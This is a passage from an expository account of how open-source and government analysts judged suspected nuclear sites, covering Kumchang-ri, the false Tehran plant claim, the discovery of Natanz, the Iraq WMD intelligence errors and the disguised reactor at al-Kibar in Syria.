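The published findings do not explain what the tunnels were for. NTI describes testimony from a North Korean major that the tunnels vented exhaust from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. This account is second-hand, from a Chinese debriefing translated into Korean. It is also hard to reconcile with two inspections that found the tunnels empty, and a 30-kilometre exhaust duct would be an unlikely design.

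### A possible explosives test site nearby

In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (February 2026), Albright and Faragasso identified a different site about one kilometre from the tunnels. They think North Korea used it to test the conventional explosives that compress a nuclear weapon's core. Several North Asian officials had told their institute that such a test site existed at Kumchang-ri, but not exactly where it was. The institute then searched the area on Google Earth and found a bunker beside a cleared pad, with probable blast craters 5 to 7.8 metres wide.

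The human sources thus prompted the search and gave a rough location, which satellite images narrowed down. The identification remains uncertain because nobody has inspected the site. Strategic Sentinel, another group of analysts, had earlier labelled it a missile launch site. Albright and Faragasso consider the layout more consistent with explosives testing. Even if they are right, this would not vindicate the 1998 claim, because explosives tests require neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and the earliest image they describe is from 2010.

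### The secret plant that wasn't in Tehran

The false alarm at Kumchang-ri began with satellite pictures, while a later one about Tehran came from human sources. On 24 February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group that had publicised the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, announced that it had found another secret plant. Iran was then in the final stages of negotiating a nuclear deal with other governments. According to The Washington Times (2015), the group said that Iran had been enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges deep under the suburbs of Tehran since 2008. Naharnet's *Iran Opposition Unveils 'Secret' Tehran Nuclear Site* reported that the group attributed the information to highly placed sources within the Iranian regime.

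The site belonged to Matiran, a company that makes identity documents. Lewis's team had already checked old satellite images and found no trace of the digging that an underground plant would have needed. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, added that snow lay on the ground where warm air from ventilation should have melted it. In more than a dozen images over ten years, he never saw a vehicle on the grounds. He also noted that the site had no substation or high-voltage lines, but this is weaker evidence because a city's ordinary supply could power a small centrifuge plant.

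The NCRI had described four narrow halls joined by a single passage. In *Computer Aided Modeling*, Lewis compares this layout with three-dimensional models of known centrifuge plants in Iran and North Korea. A plant needs a lot of room for the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and removes it, and the halls seemed too cramped for that.

The group's photograph of a lead-lined door did the most to discredit its claim. The group said the door was installed underground at the site to contain radiation, but enrichment plants emit little radiation and do not need such doors. Outside analysts found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that makes vault doors. The full image showed windows, so the door could not have been underground, and Lewis matched the surroundings to other photographs of the company's factory.

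His team also found a European contractor who had been to Matiran. He had recorded his drives there from a Tehran hotel with a satellite-navigation app and uploaded them to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. Lewis explains in *Civil Data* that the timed tracks went straight into the site, without long stops at the checkpoints the NCRI had described. The contractor confirmed by email that Matiran made identity documents and regularly received foreign visitors. He had never seen a basement there and could not say what one might contain, but inviting foreigners into the building above a secret enrichment plant would have been a strange risk for Iran to take.

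The team refuted the claim within a week, according to Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*. The US government said it did not believe the NCRI, and the nuclear talks continued without an inspection of the site.

### Why one error cost so much more

Lewis attributes the difference mainly to the growth of public information. In 1998 the pictures of Kumchang-ri were secret, and outsiders could not even correct newspapers' mistake about its location. By 2015 anyone could examine years of images of the Matiran site on Google Earth.

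Better public images would not have settled the argument over Kumchang-ri, because the tunnels were real and the dispute was about what North Korea intended to put in them. Only a visit could show that their layout was wrong for a reactor, and North Korea could demand something in return for letting the Americans in. The NCRI, by contrast, had described a finished plant, with a construction date, a floor plan and a photograph, each of which researchers could check without entering the site.

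An earlier claim by the NCRI was harder to test. In 2010 the group used satellite pictures of tunnels near Qazvin, west of Tehran, as evidence of another enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Analysis of New Covert Uranium Enrichment Plant Construction Claims* (2010) noted that Iran always has many tunnels under construction and that only anonymous sources linked these to centrifuges. That was a good reason to doubt the claim, but it did not show what the tunnels were for.

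Public information can also create false alarms. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and his students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than American intelligence had estimated. They were wrong, according to Defense One, but their work prompted congressional hearings and forced officials to spend time rechecking estimates that had been right.

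## Natanz in 2002: who found the enrichment plant

The NCRI, the exile group that was wrong about Tehran, had earlier been right about Natanz. On 14 August 2002 its representative in the United States, Alireza Jafarzadeh, told reporters that Iran was building one nuclear facility near Natanz, in the centre of the country, and another near Arak. Many people still credit the NCRI with discovering the Natanz facility, a uranium enrichment plant, but American officials maintain that they already knew about it.

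### The order of events

Construction had begun in 2000, according to *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), or in 2001, according to Iran Watch's *Natanz*. American analysts seem to have noticed soon afterwards. On 23 December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported in the trade newsletter NuclearFuel that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. Unnamed Western officials told him that the suspicion rested partly on high-resolution reconnaissance pictures and that purchase records supported it. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) quotes his article.

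Hibbs also reported that about six months before his article, the United States had given the IAEA some of its findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites. The agency then had a few staff in Vienna examine commercial satellite pictures of the sites. That would date the US tip to late June, only about seven weeks before the NCRI's press conference, so a small error in this rough date could mean the tip came after the press conference. But Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press that December.

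Other accounts fit less well with an earlier American briefing. ISIS (2003), the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, wrote that the IAEA had not known of Natanz until the exiles revealed it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports with that title cited here, describes ElBaradei asking an Iranian vice president in September 2002 about sites "reported in the media in August 2002". This doesn't rule out an earlier briefing, because ElBaradei may have preferred to ask about a press report, which he could quote without revealing secret information.

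Iran agreed to let him visit but postponed the trip from October to December and then to February. In October, according to the headline of Hibbs's article, the United States briefed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, on a "suspected Iranian enrichment plant". The public did not hear that description until December.

### The exiles' description

Jafarzadeh placed the site on the old road from Kashan to Natanz, 40 kilometres southeast of Kashan and opposite the village of Deh-Zireh. He named two construction companies and the head of the project. He said Iran was disguising the work as a scheme to hold back the desert and buying equipment through a front company, Kala-Electric, and he gave the company's Tehran address.

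His published remarks about Natanz do not mention enrichment or centrifuges. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day that the NCRI had called the site a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium into reactor fuel and cannot raise the uranium's share of uranium-235. The exiles had therefore given a location but misidentified the plant.

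### How ISIS read the images

ISIS used the NCRI's directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, an American satellite company, and found an image of the site taken on 16 September 2002. A single archived image then cost about $3,000 to $4,000 (Pabian 2015, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*). Few outsiders could have afforded to search the Iranian desert image by image without a location.

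The most striking features were two halls under construction underground. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, measured each at about 190 by 170 metres, or roughly 32,000 square metres. A 7,700-square-metre underground service building stood beside them, and a road led down into the excavation. US officials put the thickness of the halls' walls at more than two metres. Above ground, six large buildings stood inside their own security fence. Apart from their entrances, these had no skylights or roof exhausts, and each pair had its own air conditioning. Such buildings would suit the careful work of assembling centrifuges, but also many other kinds of manufacturing.

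On 12 December ISIS (2002) published its conclusion that the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and "possibly has a uranium enrichment plant", most likely one using gas centrifuges. ISIS said it inferred the type from the nature of the buildings but did not explain how. One possible reason is the amount of power that halls of that size would need. Diffusion halls covering 64,000 square metres would use about 160 megawatts at the heat output per square metre that Zhang and von Hippel give for Lanzhou and Portsmouth, or 640 megawatts at Wood and colleagues' figure. Centrifuge halls of the same size would need only about 10 megawatts. ISIS described no power supply large enough for diffusion.

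Corey Hinderstein of ISIS was much surer about Arak than about Natanz. In CNN's *Experts Believe Iran May Be Developing Nuclear Capabilities* (2002), she called Arak a heavy water plant, citing a Z-shaped structure and its similarity to plants in Pakistan and elsewhere. Heavy water is used in one type of reactor that can make plutonium. She had no such distinctive shape to cite at Natanz. In another interview that day, CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), she said only that the plant was "possibly using gas centrifuges".

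Neither ISIS nor the IAEA identified Natanz as an enrichment plant from satellite images alone. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* (2003) reports that ISIS based its judgement of Arak on its interpretation of the image, but its judgement of Natanz on the image and unspecified "other sources". The IAEA had set up its own imagery unit in 2001. According to ISIS, the agency worked out in autumn 2002 that Natanz was an enrichment plant, using commercial images together with information from member states.

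The September image showed the halls before the builders had covered them. On 13 December, the State Department's spokesperson told reporters that earth already covered some of the underground structures (Boucher, 2002, *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran’s Nuclear Program*). By February 2003, a roof hid almost all of the smaller building's interior, as another DigitalGlobe image obtained by ISIS shows. Analysts who first looked at the site after the builders had finished would have learned much less about what lay underneath.

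### Size and purpose

In March 2003 Albright and Hinderstein estimated the plant's capacity from its floor area. They rounded the two halls to 60,000 square metres and allowed roughly one square metre per centrifuge, which gave room for about 50,000 machines. At up to 5 SWU per machine a year, the plant could reach 250,000 SWU a year, not far below Lanzhou's eventual 300,000. Iran had told the IAEA three weeks earlier that it planned more than 50,000 centrifuges, so the match between the two figures does not independently test the method.

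They thought the plant's large size supported Iran's claim that it wanted fuel for power reactors. Iran was planning reactors with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts, and enriching their fuel would take about 600,000 SWU a year. But the same halls could also produce highly enriched uranium, and 10,000 SWU a year, a twenty-fifth of the plant's estimated capacity, could make enough for three weapons.

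Boucher took the underground construction as evidence that Iran had never meant to declare the plant. Albright and Hinderstein thought Iran had most likely built underground to protect the plant from air attack. Iran could have feared such an attack even on a civil plant, since Israel had attacked Osirak. Albright and Hinderstein also warned that a country able to build Natanz could make the several thousand centrifuges needed for a smaller, secret plant. Iran later built such a plant at Fordow.

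### Inside the plant

President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant in a television speech on 9 February 2003, and ElBaradei visited it on 21 February. He saw about 160 centrifuges in an above-ground pilot plant, connected in a cascade, in which gas passes from one group of machines to the next. The centrifuges contained no uranium. There were also parts for another 1,000 machines.

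A State Department official said the IAEA was "taken aback" by this progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA 'Taken Aback' By Speed Of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2003). Just before the visit, ISIS had written that the plant appeared to be several years from completion. That estimate was reasonable for the open pits, but satellite images could not show the centrifuges inside the finished buildings.

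The visit and Iran's declaration confirmed what Natanz was for, but they did not show that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by building it. Under an old rule, Iran only had to provide design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Boucher said every other state with safeguarded material had accepted a duty to report earlier, and Iran accepted it on 26 February. The violations the IAEA reported in June instead concerned nuclear material, including natural uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without declaring it.

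### Particles at Natanz and Kalaye Electric

Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. Centrifuge experts who visited for the agency in June 2003 did not believe this. They recognised the machines as an early European design and judged that nobody could reach the level seen at Natanz from published information and computer simulations alone. Iran then changed its account, saying that the programme had begun in 1985 rather than 1997 and that it had obtained centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

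Environmental samples contradicted Iran more directly. Between March and June, inspectors swabbed the pilot plant before any uranium was due to enter it, as they routinely do at new plants so that they can tell later traces from earlier ones. On 11 June the agency told Iran that it had found particles of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's second report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2003). Iran replied that the particles must have arrived on imported centrifuge parts. Further analysis found two types of highly enriched uranium and differences between samples from different centrifuge casings.

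The agency also wanted to sample the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, evidently the "Kala-Electric" that Jafarzadeh had named. Iran admitted that workers had made centrifuge parts there. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but refused to let them take samples until August. By then the inspectors could see that Iran had altered the premises considerably, and they warned that this might affect the results.

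The IAEA's November report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), states that the samples still contained particles of both highly enriched and low enriched uranium. On 21 October, ten days before an IAEA deadline, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The tests also explained why 1.9 kg of the gas was missing from two storage cylinders, a loss Iran had earlier blamed on leaking valves.

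The particles helped to expose these undeclared tests, but they did not show that Iran had made weapon-grade uranium, because the machines could have picked them up in another country. Iran said that it had never enriched beyond 1.2 percent with centrifuges. In November 2003 the agency was still tracing the highly enriched particles, and in 2005 it reported that its analysis tended to support Iran's explanation for most of them.

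### Four claims to the discovery

The exiles' strongest claim to credit is that they were the first to name the site in public. Their information about Kalaye Electric was also valuable, and they said they had sources inside the Iranian government. John Negroponte, a former head of US intelligence, later credited "sources inside of Iran who are opposed to the regime" (quoted in Lewis, 2007, *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*). But Negroponte did not hold that post in 2002, and he was speaking about who had made the secret public.

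Lewis believes someone leaked American findings to the NCRI, which then got the details wrong, but he does not identify the leaker. Satellites could not have revealed some of what Jafarzadeh reported, such as a quarrel between Iran's atomic energy organisation and the local governor's office, which had not been told what the project was. If those details were true, they came from someone with inside knowledge, though that person may have been working for an intelligence service rather than the exiles.

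The Americans have the best-supported claim to have known about the plant first. In 2004 George Tenet, who had headed the CIA in 2002, said the claim that the agencies had been surprised was "flat wrong". The following year Newsweek quoted current and former officials saying that policymakers had received all the exiles' major revelations earlier, from other sources. These officials had an interest in defending their agencies' record. Hibbs's report is stronger evidence because he published it within months of the events and ElBaradei confirmed part of it.

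Even so, Hibbs's account doesn't make clear what first alerted analysts. Suspicious purchases may have prompted them to look for a plant, which they then located with satellites. Or they may have first noticed two huge pits in the desert, which would make Natanz one of the few cases in which overhead imagery gave the first sign of a hidden facility.

A third claim is that American intelligence had a source in the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who secretly sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* says American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Arms Control Wonk called this the last piece of the puzzle. Such a source could have told the CIA that Iran was buying centrifuge technology, giving analysts a reason to look for a plant.

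Accounts conflict, however, on when the CIA recruited Tinner. The New York Times put it in 2000 and reported that information from Tinner and his family helped to "reveal Iran's atomic efforts", according to Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT*. But ISIS (2008) thought the family had most likely started working for the CIA in 2003, too late to help find Natanz. ISIS's *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report* adds that others have often exaggerated the family's role. In a Swiss television interview described in Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009), Tinner took credit for a tip about centrifuge parts bound for Libya. None of these accounts credits him with revealing Natanz's location.

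The claim that Israel was the source has the least evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the exiles, but names no source. An ISIS speaker quoted in the Washington Institute's *The Iranian Nuclear Threat and U.S. Policy (Part I)* (2003) said that American and Israeli intelligence had known of some of Iran's secret sites long before August 2002. If so, Israel could have passed on the information, but this does not show that it did.

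More than one of these claims could be true. A supplier could have revealed the purchases, an American satellite could have found the pits, and an intelligence service could have passed the location to the exiles. Governments have not released the records that would settle the matter, including those showing when the first American picture was taken, which purchases raised suspicion and what material the United States gave the IAEA. The NCRI has not named its sources.

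## Iraq in 2002 and 2003: satellite images read as evidence of weapons that did not exist

In October 2002, two months after the NCRI's announcement about Natanz, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapon programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since.

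Two official inquiries compared the estimate with the intelligence behind it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence conducted one and published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). President Bush appointed a commission, known as the Robb-Silberman commission after its chairmen, to conduct the other. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, traced the chemical error mainly to satellite pictures and the nuclear error mainly to a purchase of aluminium tubes.

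### The tanker trucks

The agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year. They based the claim of new production mainly on satellite pictures of trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots from March 2002. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs that the loads might be chemical weapons. The most important sign was the distinctive "Samarra-type" tanker truck, which Iraq had regularly used in chemical weapon shipments in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war. They also noticed unusual security, which they associated with an elite guard force, and freshly graded soil, which they thought might hide traces of chemicals.

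The commission set out how the analysts got from the trucks to a production programme:

1. Pictures showed the tankers at suspect sites.
2. The tankers meant that chemical weapons were present.
3. There were so many shipments that Iraq must already have issued chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step was an observation. Suppose each of the other three had an 80 percent chance of being right if the step before it was right. The chance that Iraq had restarted production would then be:

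0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 percent

The agencies nevertheless stated without qualification that production had resumed. The commission called this "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first.

The second step was wrong. After the war, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses American satellite images, re-examined images of the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the sites with the strongest signs. Drawing on interviews with the site's former commanders, it concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. It also found that the soil grading could be routine, and it could not confirm that the elite guard had been involved. The Iraq Survey Group inspected two of the most suspicious sites in depth and found no chemical munitions.

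The commission thought analysts should have considered that the tankers might be there to supply water or put out fires. The analysts knew that such trucks had accompanied chemical weapons, but they also needed to know how often the trucks appeared at ordinary depots. Suppose that tankers visit 90 percent of depots with chemical weapons and 60 percent of depots without them. If an analyst starts out thinking that a depot is equally likely to be either kind, seeing a tanker raises the chance of chemical weapons only to:

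0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent

If large depots usually kept a tanker in case of fire, tankers at 11 sites would not make the case much stronger, because the same innocent explanation would apply to all of them.

### More pictures, more trucks

Until 2000, American satellites over Iraq mainly supported the aircraft that patrolled the no-fly zones, where Iraqi planes were banned. A study that year recommended paying more attention to suspected weapon sites, and imaging of such sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002. The United States began its expanded coverage in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see the new truck movements.

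A small example shows how this could mislead them. Suppose that tankers stand at a depot on 30 percent of days and that this never changes. The expected number of sightings is:

sightings = satellite passes × share of days when tankers are present

| | Passes per month | Expected sightings | Sightings per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| After the increase | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |

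If satellites pass over a site twice as often, sightings can double even though activity there has not changed. Dividing sightings by the number of passes corrects for this, but it doesn't help with a depot that satellites had not photographed before. Sightings there might jump from none to six, as if activity had just begun, and there is no earlier rate for comparison. Al Musayyib was close to this case because satellites had not photographed it regularly before March 2002. Analysts could have guarded against the mistake by looking for increases only at sites with a long run of earlier pictures, but many did not know how much coverage had changed.

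It is uncertain how much the extra pictures contributed to the error. The commission said they might explain at least part of the apparent increase in activity. One analyst told the Senate committee that colleagues received regular feedback, which helped them tell an increase in activity from an increase in collection. But two CIA analysts said they had not noticed any increase in collection, so they could hardly have corrected for it. Even a real increase in truck traffic would not have shown that the trucks carried chemical weapons.

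### Rebuilt sites and aluminium tubes

In a speech on 7 October 2002, President Bush said satellite photographs showed Iraq rebuilding facilities at sites from its former nuclear programme. But the commission reported that imagery showed only some construction at one possible nuclear site around 2000, gave little insight into its purpose and added nothing else to the nuclear case. In their estimate, the agencies highlighted a site at Al-Tahadi, where new buildings could have housed a production line for magnets, which centrifuges use, though the two sources on the magnets had said the magnets were probably for missiles. The agencies also wrote that many of the site's staff came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but those staff had worked on calutrons.

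As late as December 2000, US intelligence agencies thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. They obtained samples from a shipment bound for Iraq. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin the uranium gas, but experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

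The Senate committee published dimensions that favour the rockets. Zippe and Beams, in the table, are centrifuge designs named after their inventors.

| | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |

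The tubes Iraq wanted had the same dimensions and alloy as its declared rocket tubes. The CIA argued that they resembled both the Zippe and Beams centrifuge designs, but they matched the Zippe rotor in inside diameter and the Beams rotor in length and wall thickness. When Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq would build, a CIA analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could say.

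Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but only poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. Its prototype from before the 1991 war, which used carbon fibre rotors, had been four to five times as effective. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any state seeking a bomb had run. The committee saw no reports that Iraq was also trying to buy the end caps, bearings and other parts that so many centrifuges would need.

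The CIA had a contractor spin the tubes to see whether they were strong enough to serve as rotors. The target was 90,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and in 31 tests only one tube reached it without apparent damage, running for 65 minutes. Others deformed at slightly higher speeds. Energy Department analysts said that a usable rotor should survive about 20 percent above its operating speed, or 108,000 rpm, because it has to run continuously for years. The CIA analyst responsible said he had not consulted them because the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

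The CIA also relied on the US Army's rocket experts, who called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. These experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets, although the Energy Department had circulated them within the government in 2001. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa. According to the commission, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee, however, that he had twice asked a foreign government for the information and received nothing.

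The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It pointed to other purchases and to reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall conclusion. An Energy Department analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

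### What the inspectors found

International inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002. An engineer from the rocket programme told the IAEA why Iraq had asked for such precisely made tubes. His ministry had ordered improvements to the rockets without major changes to the design, so he had tightened the specifications. Inspectors traced the approvals through the ministry's files and found that each change matched a new request to suppliers.

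The IAEA also examined documents describing the supposed uranium deal with Niger and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date fell on a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received the documents the previous October, but the CIA had not checked whether they were genuine.

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei reported to the UN Security Council that the agency had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. He also reported no sign of renewed nuclear work in the buildings that satellite images had shown to be new or rebuilt since 1998. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

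American analysts had underrated UN inspectors before, as Ellen Laipson, a former senior intelligence official, describes in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*. In the mid to late 1990s, the inspectors began to doubt that Iraq still had stocks of banned weapons. She writes that by then the inspectors knew more about Iraq than any government did, but that American analysts assumed a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were.

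### Powell's satellite pictures

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He said "solid sources" supported every statement he made. His department's analysts had marked 38 items in an early draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or corrected 28 of them.

One set of pictures showed 15 bunkers at Taji, a munitions depot. Powell said four of them contained active chemical munitions, according to PBS (2003). *Powell at U.N*, from the US military news service DVIDS, reports that he pointed to decontamination trucks parked outside and to special security buildings for monitoring leaks. He also admitted, "We don't know precisely what Iraq was moving." The Iraq Survey Group later concluded with high confidence that Iraq's arsenal contained no chemical weapons. It did recover some old ones, all made before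 the 1991 war.

Powell used pictures of Al Musayyib to argue that Iraq was moving chemical weapons into the field, and the Senate committee found problems with three of his statements:

- He said Iraq had used the site this way for at least three years, but the imagery showed possible shipments only in spring 2002.
- He said a human source had confirmed the movements at the time of the pictures. The source had described possible shipments between August and November, months later.
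- He said Iraq had scraped away the topsoil to hide chemical traces. The imagery report had noted that ammunition depots commonly grade the soil to prevent fires.

Another picture showed trucks at the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute on 25 November 2002, two days before inspections resumed. Powell called the convoy "something we almost never see" there. An imagery analyst who had reviewed older pictures of the institute thought such traffic was routine, as did several colleagues. Another analyst did his own review and still considered it unusual. Their agency kept to the second analyst's view and did not tell Powell about the disagreement. The first analyst told the committee that the agency had no procedure for an independent review when its analysts disagreed.

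Powell also showed a ballistic missile site. The agencies did better on missiles, since Iraq was developing some that exceeded the UN's range limit of 150 kilometres. But they were wrong to think it had also kept a small force of older Scud missiles.

### Human sources who were wrong

The biological weapons case rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who invented a story that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports. Only one American intelligence official met him before the war. That official warned colleagues about him the day before Powell's speech, but the warning never reached Powell.

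Satellite pictures from 2001 could have helped expose the human source, because they contradicted what he had said about the mobile plants. The imagery was more reliable than the source in this case, but analysts decided that Iraq must have disguised the site.

Curveball also influenced the chemical estimate. A senior analyst told the commission that specialists had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapon programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because a country hiding biological weapons would probably hide chemical ones too.

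Other informants proved unreliable too. One said that Iraq had built a weapon that was nuclear, biological and chemical at once. Analysts dismissed this as absurd but accepted his claims about nerve gas. Another said that a factory made castor oil for sarin. Castor beans can yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts corrected his mistake and assumed that the factory could make both. The CIA had few better sources to check such stories against, and after 1998 it had no dedicated sources of its own on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical programmes.

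Several people told American intelligence before the war that Iraq no longer had such weapons, but officers tended to treat these reports as deliberate deception.

### How the surprise of 1991 affected the analysts

Analysts had missed Iraq's calutrons before the 1991 war and were determined not to underestimate the country again. A later intelligence review found that in 2002 they feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had banned weapons, given its record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors, but analysts wrongly came to treat this suspicion as an assumption. CIA nuclear analysts said that only a reliable and very well-placed source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

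This made it almost impossible for any evidence to change the analysts' minds. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story. When they found little sign of a nuclear programme, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it well. But they should have expected to find nothing if there was no programme. Even if Iraq could have hidden a programme perfectly, finding nothing would have been equally likely with or without one, so it could not be evidence that Iraq had one.

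Between June 2000 and January 2003, technical sensors other than cameras and listening equipment produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraq's suspected weapons, more than 800 of them on nuclear matters. None gave a definitive sign of banned work, and the reports had little influence on the estimate. The lack of such a sign could not have ruled out a small centrifuge plant, but it gave analysts another reason to question their assumption.

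At Kumchang-ri, too, analysts had treated ambiguous features as signs of a particular weapon programme. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) describes a general weakness in technical analysis, which tends to assemble scattered pieces into a coherent programme. Kerr, Wolfe and their colleagues, all former senior intelligence officers, note that the agencies' work on Iraqi politics and society was largely accurate, but weapons analysts made little use of it. The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the invasion that Saddam Hussein had wanted both to end sanctions and to look strong. He therefore destroyed his chemical and biological weapons but stayed evasive about whether he still had them. The weapons analysts never seriously considered this possibility.

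Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' conclusions. Laipson thought the commission had understated the strain of working for officials who openly disdained views other than their own. The commission reported that the approaching war had pushed analysts towards worst-case judgements, because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had.

The same assumption shaped the search for new information. The Senate committee reviewed the instructions that told American officers what to ask human sources about Iraq's weapons, and none included a question about whether Iraq had such weapons.

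## Al-Kibar: a disguised reactor identified from photographs taken inside it

In April 2007 Israel showed the American government photographs of what looked like a nuclear reactor under construction in the Syrian desert. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, reports that President Bush, mindful of the mistakes about Iraq, ordered his intelligence chiefs to check the claim and told them, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." The building stood near al-Kibar, beside the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. The United States said nothing in public until 24 April 2008, when officials presented their evidence to Congress and reporters.

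### Six years of suspicion

The suspicion began in 2001, when American intelligence learned that North Korean nuclear organisations were cooperating with senior Syrian officials, according to the transcript *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Analysts went back to older reports that they had not understood at the time and dated the contacts to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the work was probably nuclear, because of which North Koreans were involved, but they did not know where it was happening. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, searched satellite pictures of the area and found a large unidentified building near the river.

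The officials refused to say how they had learned of the contacts or the region. Oleson repeats a Der Spiegel report that in spring 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed a suspicious number of telephone calls between North Korea and al-Kibar itself. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account, in which they had no region to search until 2005, or with the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman's description of Syrian secrecy, retold in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026). Mohammed Suleiman, the general who ran the project, feared Israeli eavesdropping and had sensitive messages carried on paper by motorcycle couriers. Intercepts probably helped, but it is doubtful that they pinpointed the site.

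Israel started later. Amos Yadlin, who was its military intelligence chief in 2006, said in August 2026 that Israel's knowledge of Syria's nuclear work and its links with North Korea was then "5 or 6 out of 100".

### A reactor inside a box

Analysts could locate the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was for. They saw no massive electricity supply or ventilation, and above all no cooling system. After finishing the main reactor hall, Syrian builders had added thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid an outline much like that of the Yongbyon reactor. Israeli intelligence called the building "the Cube". It also stood in a canyon, behind an earth bank that blocked the view from below.

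The disguise worked partly because the analysts looked too late. The only sharp older satellite pictures they found showed a building with its exterior already complete. At Natanz, by contrast, a commercial satellite had photographed the underground halls before the builders covered them.

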